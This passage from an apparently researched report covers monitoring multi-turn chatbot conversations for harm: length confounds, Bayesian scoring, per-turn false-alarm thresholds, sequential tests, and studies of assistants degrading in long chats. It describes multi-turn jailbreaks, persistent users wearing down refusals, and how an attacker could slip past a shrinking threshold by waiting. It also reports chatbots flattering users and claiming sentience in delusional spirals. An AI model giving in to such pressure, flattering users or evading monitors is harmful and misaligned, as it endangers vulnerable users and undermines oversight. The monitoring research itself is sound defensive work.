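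The mental-health results also show that it is easier to recognise a dangerous conversation than to identify when it becomes dangerous. Recall on individual messages was only 57 per cent. In about a third of the risky conversations, the system first flagged the risk at least one turn after the psychologists did. Part of this delay arises because the psychologists often disagreed about the exact turn. Still, a user in crisis may have received one or two unsuitable replies before the system flagged the risk.

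PsychoPass gives a much weaker signal, but an early one. It is usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. PsychoPass had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.70 with six turns, and still 0.61 with only the first two. Llama Guard 4, which looks for harmful content, was down to 0.49 with four turns. Harmful content tends to come late in these attacks, so a content filter has little to find at first.

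A precision of about 0.3 means that roughly seven in ten flags were wrong, compared with nearly eight in ten if conversations had been flagged at random. The false alarms were failed attacks, which a company might not mind flagging. The test included no ordinary conversations, so it didn't measure how often PsychoPass would flag those.

Detecting an attack does not necessarily stop it. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to read the dialogue and add a warning to the user's message when it detected likely bad intent. On GPT-4.1, an older model, the warnings cut the average success rate of three attack methods from 83 to 41 per cent. With five other moderators, the average was between 66 and 79 per cent. Even with the warnings, one of the three methods still succeeded 90 per cent of the time. The warnings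 also slightly lowered the assistant's score on a test of general knowledge.

### How length can mislead a classifier

The first version of PsychoPass had an AUROC of 0.99, almost entirely because of the number of turns. Ozmen and Majumdar had capped the attacks at eight turns. Failed attacks ran for all eight, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average, so a classifier could score well by treating short conversations as dangerous. Removing the turn count made no difference, because the length of the path contained the same information. The score fell to 0.70 or below only when the researchers compared conversations of equal length.

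Mishra and colleagues point out that in CoSafe, an older dataset, every harmful session has three user turns and every harmless session has one, so length alone separates them perfectly. A monitor trained on CoSafe would learn to flag long conversations, while one trained on the PsychoPass attacks would learn to flag short ones. We can't infer anything about real users from either pattern. This conflict between the datasets is probably the best evidence for keeping turn counts out of a classifier, at least until someone has measured their value on real traffic.

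Mishra and colleagues therefore built a test in which every session has eight user turns and each harmful session has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. They also trained their scorer to ignore turn position. During training, a second component predicted the turn number from the scorer's internal state, and they adjusted the scorer to make this prediction harder. The scorer's AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.99. At a threshold chosen to catch 90 per cent of harmful sessions, the share of harmless sessions flagged fell from 45 per cent to under 1 per cent.

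In the same test, a crude measure of trajectory did little better than elapsed time. It combined topic change, sensitive details disclosed and a declining rate of refusals, had an AUROC of 0.60, and would have flagged two thirds of the harmless sessions. People often change the subject, as the woman might if she moved from her brother to their childhood. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, made no mistakes when it read the full transcripts, but the sessions came from templates and were probably easier to tell apart than real ones. Mishra and colleagues consider full reading too slow and costly for routine use. At their estimate of $0.0003 a session, however, reading a million of these short sessions would cost about $300, so the delay of one to three seconds seems the more serious objection.

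### When timing adds nothing

If a monitor can extract everything relevant from the text, also knowing the timing does not change the chance of harm. In probability notation, P(harm | text, timing) = P(harm | text).

The turn count adds no information when a monitor has the full transcript, because the monitor can count the turns. Elapsed time and pace can add information that the text lacks. If a user writes "I'm going to bed" and then sends another message, the text is the same whether two minutes or eight hours have passed. The length of that gap may be no help in detecting harm, but that claim needs evidence.

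The equation also assumes that the monitor reads and understands everything. Real monitors often read or understand only part of it, and then even the turn count can provide information they missed.

Sometimes the software has removed the content. Once a coding agent's history has been summarised, a detail that seemed unimportant at turn 20 may be missing when it matters at turn 90. Classifiers also cut text to save computation. The detector that Hu and colleagues built keeps only the last 24 messages, and only the first 256 tokens or so of each. It would keep the last 12 of the 150 turns in the woman's evening, and if her pasted emails were among them, fewer than 200 of their 7,500 words. In such cases the turn count shows how much the monitor has not processed, which is a reason to fetch the original messages, if the company still has them, rather than to suspect her.

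Sometimes the provider has no stored content to judge, because some business customers have agreements under which it keeps none of their prompts or replies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers judge each interaction alone, and that some serious risks become visible only across several. OpenAI plans to address this with Private Safety Processing, which lets automated systems read related interactions together. The content stays on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's systems under encryption keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic instead required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data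 logs* (2026). Judging trajectories therefore requires either stored content or a system like OpenAI's. A provider with neither could still count requests, but it would learn little about their purpose from the count.

Harm can also be spread over several sessions or accounts. Safety summaries cover part of this problem, but only for a single user and a few kinds of harm. They would not help if three people each asked for a third of a dangerous procedure. Session timers would not help either, because each session could be short.

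Finally, a session may be too long to read properly. Monitors may become less accurate on long transcripts, and frequent rereading takes a lot of compute. If a monitor reread the woman's whole conversation after each of her 150 turns, at 600 tokens a turn, it would read nearly seven million tokens to check about 90,000, not counting the emails. Software can reuse some of this work, but a company with millions of users will probably still read some sessions less often or less thoroughly than others. It could use the turn count to trigger a full reading without giving length any weight in judging harm.

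## The case for timing as one piece of evidence among several

A company can also treat a session's length as evidence, and adjust its estimate of the risk according to how much the length adds to what the content already shows. People who favour this statistical approach want companies to measure how much that is, while those who want monitors to judge content alone tend to assume it is nothing.

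### Combining a turn count with a content flag

Bayes' rule gives the method. Start with the odds that a session is harmful, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common that evidence is in harmful sessions than in harmless ones:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | harmless)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in 10,000 is harmful, and that 20 per cent of harmful sessions and 2 per cent of harmless ones pass 100 turns. Passing 100 turns then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. A company that investigated every session that passed 100 turns would investigate about 1,000 harmless sessions for each harmful one and would miss 80 per cent of the harmful ones.

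A classifier that flags half of all harmful sessions and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 500, so a flag alone raises the risk to about 5 per cent. If length and flags are independent given the label, the two ratios for a long, flagged session multiply to 5,000 and the risk is about 33 per cent. Independence here means that the classifier flags long and short harmful sessions at the same rate, and likewise for harmless sessions. A million sessions would divide up as follows.

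| Sessions | Harmful | Harmless | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| More than 100 turns | 20 | 19,998 | 0.1% |
| Flagged | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Flagged, 100 turns or fewer | 40 | 980 | 3.9% |
| Flagged, more than 100 turns | 10 | 20 | 33% |

Turn count is nearly useless alone but quite informative among flagged sessions, because the classifier has already filtered out most of the harmless ones. But 40 of the 50 harmful sessions that the classifier caught were short. Turn count is therefore a good way to decide which flagged sessions to review first, but the short ones still need review.

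A likelihood ratio of 500 is realistic for some classifiers, at least on ordinary traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, including probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The likelihood ratio for each detector is the share of short attack prompts it caught divided by the share of ordinary coding prompts it flagged. This ratio is about 130 for the probe they chose for further work, about 300 for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 900 for a probe designed by an automated search. The last figure is rough because it depends on a false-alarm rate rounded to 0.1 per cent.

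The same three detectors have ratios of only about 14, 6 and 17 when compared against harmless questions about security, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence when the person flagged studies security than when they usually ask for help with web pages.

Monitors for agents also produce many false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that, across four combinations of monitor and dataset, between 39.4 and 57.9 per cent of alarms concerned safe runs. The monitors' own scores did little to separate these from the true alarms. A second signal could help separate them if it errs in different cases.

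### When length and content overlap

If length and flags are not independent, multiplying 10 by 500 counts some of the evidence twice. The correct second factor is the likelihood ratio of length among flagged sessions only. In the table, 20 per cent of the true alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones come from long sessions, so the ratio is still 10. If 100 of the 1,000 false alarms came from long sessions instead of 20, the risk in a long flagged session would be 10 in 110, or 9 per cent. If 200 did, long sessions would be equally common among true and false alarms, and the turn count would add no information beyond the flag. If more than 200 did, a high turn count would be evidence that the alarm was false.

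A classifier's accuracy can depend on the length of the input. One of the probes Kramár and colleagues tested had a likelihood ratio of about 280 on short prompts but 13 on very long ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens, because its false-alarm rate rose from 0.3 to 7.8 per cent. A company using that probe should give a flag on a very long input much less weight than a flag on a short one. The likelihood ratio of the probe the researchers chose fell less, from about 130 to 80.

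Timing signals also overlap with each other. A session of 150 turns will usually also take a long time and use many tokens, so multiplying the likelihood ratios for all three would count much the same fact three times. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of agents, whose agreement is informative only if their errors are sufficiently independent.

In practice, a company would fit a statistical model, such as a logistic regression, to sessions that reviewers had labelled, using the classifier's score and the turn count as inputs. The model estimates how much the turn count adds to the prediction when the score stays the same. If the score already reflects length, the estimate should be close to zero.

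### Hazard and cumulative risk

Long sessions can fail more often simply because they have more turns. If a session that hasn't yet failed has the same chance h of failing at each turn, its chance of failing within n turns is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this model to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need, its success rate has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks, but if it reaches the third hour, it is no more likely to fail in that hour than it was in the first. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life.

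When the risk of failure is the same at every turn, a limit of 100 turns per chat reduces failures only by reducing the total number of turns. If the woman from the earlier example reached the limit and sent her last 50 messages in a new chat, the expected number of failures would be the same.

Even the measured hazard is misleading, because real users differ in their hazards. Suppose 10 per cent of sessions belong to people who keep trying to get a harmful answer and have a 5 per cent chance of getting one at every turn, while everyone else has a 0.1 per cent chance. These chances never change, so there is no drift. The average hazard on the first turn is 0.59 per cent. If everyone stays until their first failure, most of the persistent users have dropped out of the count by turn 51, and the hazard among the remaining sessions is 0.14 per cent, which makes the assistant look about four times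 safer than it did on the first turn.

The same two groups can also produce a rising hazard. Suppose ordinary users have a 20 per cent chance of leaving after each turn, because they have got what they came for, while persistent users stay until they succeed. By turn 11, persistent users account for 38 per cent of open sessions, and the hazard has risen to 2 per cent. The assistant appears more than three times as dangerous as it did at the start, although again it has not drifted.

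The rise can help predict harm whatever its cause. A session still open at turn 11 is more likely to belong to a persistent user, and a risk score can use that. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because sending the assistant its instructions again might help if the assistant has drifted but would not change which users remain. In the case where everyone stays, a limit at turn 50 would interrupt the safest sessions.

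Researchers who study agents face the same difficulty. Later analyses of METR's data suggested that an agent's hazard falls during a task, which led Ord to abandon the constant-hazard model in 2026. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that these data cannot establish a falling hazard, because each task has only one length and tasks differ in difficulty. If success rates decline gradually enough with task length, tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards can all produce exactly the same curve.

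Under some assumptions, running each task several times can distinguish these cases, because it shows how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. The nearest equivalent for chats would be comparing several sessions from the same user, which requires the company to link them.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally risky in short and long tasks. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic, in which the 24-step chains were the first half of the 48-step ones. In the pilot experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chains and 573 of 800 runs of the long ones. A follow-up suggested that most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The same step was therefore riskier in some tasks than in others, and a step counter alone would not have shown which tasks were riskier.

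How the hazard changes over time also varies between models. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), models played characters who had to resist eating something for about 20 simulated minutes. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and nearly flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly gave in during the first few minutes, and Llama 3.1 8B's hazard peaked once early and once late. These are older models in an artificial task, but the differences suggest that a company should re-estimate how much weight to give turn count whenever it changes its model.

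Survival analysis is the usual tool for such estimates because it can handle conversations that end before anything goes wrong. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies it to 36,951 turns in which users pressed nine models to contradict themselves. The effect of some important warning signs changed during the conversation, so a fixed multiplier for each sign did not fit the data.

### Checking every turn

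Session length also affects monitors that don't use it as a signal. Suppose a monitor scores each turn and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, false alarms accumulate over a session just as failures do at a constant hazard rate.

| Turns in session | Chance of a false alarm at 0.1% per turn | Per-turn rate needed to hold the session to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.33% |
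| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.02% |
| 150 | 14% | 0.007% |
| 200 | 18% | 0.005% |

This monitor is very unlikely to wrongly flag a user who asks three quick questions. The woman with 150 turns has a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm, so if she spent every evening like that, the monitor would wrongly flag her about once a week. Her higher risk is an unintended effect of using the same threshold at every turn.

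Errors are rarely independent, however. If a novelist's murder scene triggers the classifier once, the next page will probably trigger it too, so the false alarms cluster in fewer sessions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold however the errors are related. If every check has the same false-alarm rate, the false-alarm rate for the whole session is at least the rate for one check and at most that rate times the number of checks. For 200 turns at 0.1 per cent, the session rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 20 per cent. A company can find its actual rate only by counting false alarms per session.

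How often repeated checking raises false alarms depends heavily on the monitor. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as monitors of solutions to hard physics questions. In one condition, the monitor saw the solution one step at a time, and the whole solution counted as flagged if any step was flagged. The weakest monitor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged about 82 per cent of the solutions that contained no error, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3 per cent. On average, the monitors did slightly worse step by step than when they saw the whole solution, although hiding the later steps may have contributed.

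Repeated checking also makes the 33 per cent in the earlier example unreliable. Suppose sessions over 100 turns average 150 turns and the others average five. Long sessions are then only 2 per cent of harmless sessions but contain 38 per cent of the turns. If false alarms occur at random turns, about 380 of the 1,000 come from long sessions instead of 20. The risk for a flagged long session is then 10 in 390, or 2.6 per cent, which is lower than the risk for a flagged session of unknown length. The risk for a flagged long session can therefore be 33 per cent or 2.6 per cent, depending on whether false alarms are spread evenly across sessions or across turns. A company that doesn't know which applies to its monitor has no basis for adding points for length.

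### Thresholds that allow for length

The simplest correction is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate equally among the turns. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a 200-turn session to 1 per cent, the monitor may wrongly flag only about one harmless turn in 20,000.

A stricter threshold also misses more harmful turns. Suppose scores for harmless turns follow a bell curve, and scores for harmful turns follow the same curve shifted up by four standard deviations. A threshold that flags 0.1 per cent of harmless turns catches 82 per cent of harmful ones. One that flags 0.005 per cent catches 54 per cent. The monitor has several chances to catch a session with several harmful turns, but only one chance if there is a single harmful turn.

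Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calculated how far an assistant's accuracy must fall for a monitor to detect it reliably over the last 20 turns of a 100-turn dialogue. With a single check and a 5 per cent false-alarm limit, accuracy must fall by 24 percentage points from 80 per cent. If the monitor checks at 67 different turns and divides the same 5 per cent among them, the fall must be 38 points. Pooling 18 dialogues reduces this to 9 points, but it can only show that the assistant is getting worse in general, not which session has gone wrong.

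An equal division also requires the company to know in advance how long the session will be. The company could instead give each turn a progressively smaller share, so that the total never exceeds 1 per cent. For example, turn n could get 1 per cent divided by n(n + 1), which is 0.5 per cent at turn 1 and about 0.009 per cent at turn 10. By turn 200, however, the monitor could wrongly flag only one harmless turn in four million, so an attacker could evade it by waiting.

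The shares don't have to shrink like this, and a company can make them larger where it expects trouble. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides an overall error budget among turns in this way, but does so to decide when a model has gathered enough information to answer.

Sequential tests add up evidence as a session continues, so its length need not be fixed in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them as a form of betting. A bettor starts with £1 and bets at each turn that the session is harmful, at odds that would be fair if it were harmless. If the session is harmless, the bettor's chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 per cent, whether there are ten turns or ten thousand. A monitor that raises an alarm at £100 will therefore wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of harmless sessions.

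Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) built such a test for agents in *E-valuator*. Another model scores the agent's work after each action, and the test compares the sequence of scores with sequences from successful and unsuccessful runs. The guarantee holds only if the odds are exactly right, but the researchers had to estimate them, so they set the alarm threshold from data. They recorded the highest value the test reached in each successful run and chose a threshold that few of these values exceeded.

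On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the limit on false alarms was set at 40 per cent. Using the raw scores broke this limit, wrongly stopping 60 per cent of successful runs while catching 84 per cent of failures. The sequential test wrongly stopped 31 per cent of successful runs and caught 78 per cent of failures. A 40 per cent limit would be far too high for a public chatbot, but the comparison shows how far uncorrected scores can exceed the chosen limit.

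The threshold based on maxima may be the most useful part of this method, because a company can apply it to any classifier. It accounts for repeated checks and clustered errors without assuming independence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed threshold chosen in a similar way, by counting false alarms over whole sequences. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, this threshold stayed within its false-alarm limit and raised alarms earlier than the sequential test, though the sequential test caught more.

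Sadhuka and colleagues had found that their own test was faster. The two groups measured speed differently, one as a fraction of the sequence and the other in steps, so the results may not conflict. For most companies, the fixed threshold is probably the better starting point because it is much simpler.

Setting thresholds separately for each step does not give the same protection. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, reports that thresholds set on short windows of data missed their false-alarm target. Thresholds set on whole trajectories met it, except on one dataset that had too few trajectories to apply the method.

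The amount of data required is modest. Gao calculates that a company needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that holds false alarms to 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. By the same formula, a limit of 1 per cent requires 299 cases, and 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000. Having this many cases supports the false-alarm limit but does not ensure that the monitor catches anything. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92, but it detected none of 38 unsafe cases when its threshold was set for a 5 per cent limit.

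### Comparing long sessions with other long sessions

A single threshold for whole sessions still leaves some users with a higher false-alarm rate than others. Because long sessions are rare, the average rate can be 1 per cent even when the rate for long sessions is 10 per cent. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold does not account for any change in scores with the turn number.

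A length-matched baseline deals with this by comparing a conversation only with harmless conversations of similar length. The woman's 150-turn conversation would trigger an alarm if its highest score were in the top 1 per cent for harmless conversations of 100 to 200 turns. Long and short conversations would then have the same false-alarm rate.

Comparing sessions only with others of similar length is fairer to people who talk a lot, but it also removes any information in length itself. If long sessions are ten times as likely to be harmful, the company has to include that when it calculates the risk. Using Bayes' rule, it can multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of the length, and then by the likelihood ratio of the flag among sessions of that length. A company that only matches for length leaves out the first ratio, perhaps deliberately.

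The baseline also has to come from users similar to those being monitored. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1 per cent of opening messages in WildChat. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0 and 3.6 per cent of opening messages in another collection of chatbot logs.

The error can be much larger when the baseline is not made up of ordinary chats. Mishra and colleagues set a threshold on CoSafe, where the comparison group includes many single-message direct attacks. When they applied it to 120 harmless multi-turn conversations, it flagged all of them. After they reset the thresholds on their own test, which includes harmless eight-turn sessions, their detectors flagged 0 to 20 per cent of about 1,000 such conversations.

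Matching conversations by turn count can also hide drift. If assistants generally get worse in long conversations, one that is failing at turn 80 looks normal beside others at the same turn. Şenol found that accuracy collapsed in dialogues meant to serve as a stable baseline, even though the questions had not become harder. To detect drift, a company should compare late turns with early ones, or with the same question asked in a fresh chat.

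### Reading more of the long sessions

A company can instead use length only to choose which sessions to read. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) notes that higher false-alarm rates are acceptable when a flag leads to further analysis rather than action against the user. Kramár and colleagues similarly use a probe to handle the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, this system made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. A company could widen the range of probe scores that count as uncertain when a session is long.

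In the earlier example, 1,000 randomly chosen sessions would contain 0.1 harmful ones on average, 1,000 long sessions would contain one, and 1,000 sessions flagged by an ordinary classifier would contain about 48. Choosing by length therefore finds ten times as many harmful sessions as choosing at random, but far fewer than using the classifier.

Even the tenfold gain disappears if the work of reviewing a session depends on the amount of text. Reading 1,000 sessions of 150 turns takes as much work as reading 30,000 sessions of five turns, and the 30,000 short sessions would contain between two and three harmful ones. Choosing sessions by length makes more sense when each review takes the same amount of work regardless of length, or when the harm in long sessions is more serious or harder for the classifier to detect.

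Reviewing long sessions more often can also distort the company's own evidence. Reviewers who read only long sessions will find harm only there. They also need a random sample of short sessions and a record of each session's chance of selection. If they read one long session in 100 and one short session in 10,000, each harmful long session they find represents 100 such sessions, and each harmful short one represents 10,000.

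Reviewers would have to read many sessions to make the estimate, because harm is rare. Even if they labelled all one million sessions in the example, they would find only 100 harmful ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of harmful sessions that pass 100 turns would run from about 12 to 28 per cent, so the likelihood ratio for length could be between 6 and 14.

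## Does an assistant behave worse as a conversation gets longer?

The likelihood ratio of 10 for long sessions was an invented number. A real ratio above 1 could arise because assistants behave worse as a conversation continues, because users do, or because people with harmful aims stay longer. A turn limit or a reminder to the assistant helps only if the length of the conversation itself causes some of the harm.

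OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

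In that example, the hazard rises, since the same kind of message gets a worse answer later in the conversation. But OpenAI gave no failure rates, and the example does not separate the effect of more messages from the effect of more time.

OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 per cent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Up to one in 20 of those conversations could still go wrong or, if the figure counts replies, a conversation with 20 sensitive replies could contain one bad one on average. The same model met OpenAI's standards in 91 per cent of suicide-related cases and 97 per cent of cases of emotional dependency, so long conversations no longer look obviously worse, though these were different tests. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025)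 describes another measure from that period, which sends the parts of a conversation that show signs of acute distress to a model chosen by OpenAI. These were reasoning models at first, but by October 2025 OpenAI was switching to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster, for users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model. The gains OpenAI reported for long conversations in May 2026 were relative improvements, so they don't show how long conversations compare with short ones either.

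### A user who keeps asking

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three models that anyone can download. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, either for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and kept pursuing the request. The classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

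In the short conversations, both sides produced two alternatives for every message, which gave a tree of 2,048 possible conversations. The researchers built ten such trees for each model and request. For the long conversations, they sampled 2,500 single paths instead. They measure depth in messages, so a depth of 101 includes 51 replies from the assistant.

| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
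|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first five steps and by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45, so a limit of 50 turns would come far too late against a user like this.

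The percentages include replies from conversations in which the model had already given in, so they don't measure the hazard, which is the chance that a model that has held out so far gives in at the next reply. If models that gave in never recovered, the hazard would be between 9 and 16 per cent per reply at first and between about 0.7 and 2 per cent after the sixth reply, so a model that had held out for six replies would be much harder to move. Models do sometimes recover, so the true pattern may differ, and finding it would require recording when each conversation first failed.

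The experiment also can't separate the effects of length and pressure, because it had no comparison in which the harmful request came after 50 turns of small talk. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this, and write that repetition, the user's accumulated messages and the assistant's earlier concessions all grew together. Later in the conversations, Llama Guard judged more of the simulated user's messages to be safe, yet the assistant's replies continued to get worse, which suggests that the history matters. But a mild follow-up can still pursue a harmful aim, and a classifier that reads a hostile conversation may judge the later replies more harshly.

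The results also come from only two requests and three fairly small models. They show that a persistent user can weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests, but a company can't use them to judge how much to worry about the woman who wrote 150 messages about her brother and never asked for anything harmful.

### The same task over more turns

Ordinary tasks allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give a model the same information in one message or in several. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues did this with 15 models and six kinds of task in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). In one example, a simulated user asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

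Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. Putting the same pieces into a single message as a list lowered it by only about 5 per cent, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on their guesses. Their best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

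The number of turns had little to do with this decline. In a follow-up, the researchers split 31 tasks into two to eight messages and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable when a task was split into just two messages, and splitting it further made little difference. A monitor that only starts checking for problems at turn 50 would miss almost all of this decline.

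Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the effect of the history. The simulated user restated the whole task in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o then succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent when the same kind of message came first. The earlier conversation therefore lowered the success rate even when the final message contained everything the model needed. But that conversation included the model's own wrong answers, so those mistakes may have caused the drop, rather than the number of turns.

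Newer models do a little better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank to 33 per cent when Laban's team repeated the test. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of extra turns that add no new requirements. The researchers took tasks already spread over several messages and inserted two questions that clarified a detail without changing it. Average accuracy across eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, fell from 55 to 51 per cent.

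They then inserted up to eight such messages with four of the models. Accuracy fell by 8 percentage points in total, with the largest drop caused by the first two messages. It fell by 21 points when the user instead used the eight messages to propose changes and then withdraw them. This is fairly good evidence that extra turns do some harm in themselves, but their content mattered more. The experiment did not separate the effect of the number of turns from the effect of the amount of text.

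The averages combine very different results across models and kinds of work. After the first two neutral questions, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88 to 58 per cent on coding but gained three or four points on maths and databases. The tested versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 stayed at or above 85 per cent on coding in every multi-turn condition. If a company estimates a weight for turn count using one model and one kind of work, that weight could easily be wrong for another.

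Training can also reduce the loss. Chen and colleagues trained four smaller models to answer a task spread over a conversation as they would if it came in one message, which raised average accuracy by about 11 percentage points. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes self-training five small models with the same aim. OpenAI trained its long-running agent model to remember its instructions better.

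Assistants sometimes do better with more turns. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites, GPT-4o did better over several turns than with every instruction in one message, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did worse. Using several turns divides the work into easier steps, but the model then has earlier turns that it can forget.

All of these tests scored whether the model completed a task. That is closer to the chance of getting through a whole conversation without failing (one minus the cumulative risk) than to the chance of failing at a given turn after no earlier failure (the hazard). The tests also measured competence rather than safety, and a model that loses track of which snowballs have melted might still refuse to help with a weapon.

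### Drift that depends on the subject

Some subjects seem to change an assistant's behaviour more than others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), several of them from Anthropic, looked for drift inside three open models. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a ghost, a pirate or a consultant, and recorded its average internal activity in each role. They then subtracted the average across all these roles from the model's activity in its normal state. The result is a direction called the assistant axis. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual role as a helpful assistant.

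The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. In coding and writing, the models stayed near their normal position. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well away from it. All four subjects had the same turn limit, so length can't explain the difference.

The position of each reply on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written. The meaning of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A practical question could bring the model back to its normal range. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B played a broker of inside information and answered several unethical requests. After a series of how-to questions, it returned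 to its normal range and then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

Length may still matter indirectly, because each user message depends on the conversation before it. The woman might start by asking how to word a text to her brother and end by asking whether the assistant understands her better than he does. The last question would probably move the model further, but she might not have asked it at turn 2.

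In separate two-turn tests, distance from the normal position had a moderate correlation with harmful replies, between 0.39 and 0.52. The study therefore tracked a risk factor for failure and did not estimate the hazard itself. It also suggests a remedy that does not depend on timing the conversation. When the researchers kept the models' activity within its usual range on the axis, harmful replies to role-playing jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on tests of ability.

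*Time-To-Inconsistency*, the survival analysis described earlier, did measure hazard. It included only conversations in which the model first answered correctly, and recorded which of up to eight challenges first produced a wrong answer. Sudden changes in meaning from one user message to the next raised the hazard sharply, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o in one of the fitted statistical models. But the total change in meaning since the start of the conversation was associated with a lower hazard, which the researchers attribute to language models adapting as the conversation develops.

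That second result is a reason not to assume that drift always accumulates, but it is hard to interpret. The total grows with every turn, so a high total may partly reflect how long the conversation has lasted. The paper also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative change failed sooner, after a median of 4.2 turns, which doesn't fit easily with a protective effect. The challenges ranged from polite doubt to emotional appeals, so a difficult one late in the sequence could look like an effect of length. The conversations were limited to eight turns, so the study can't show what happens at turn 100.

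### Long conversations and delusions

The most serious cases of drift involve the user as well as the assistant. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from using chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or excessive agreement.

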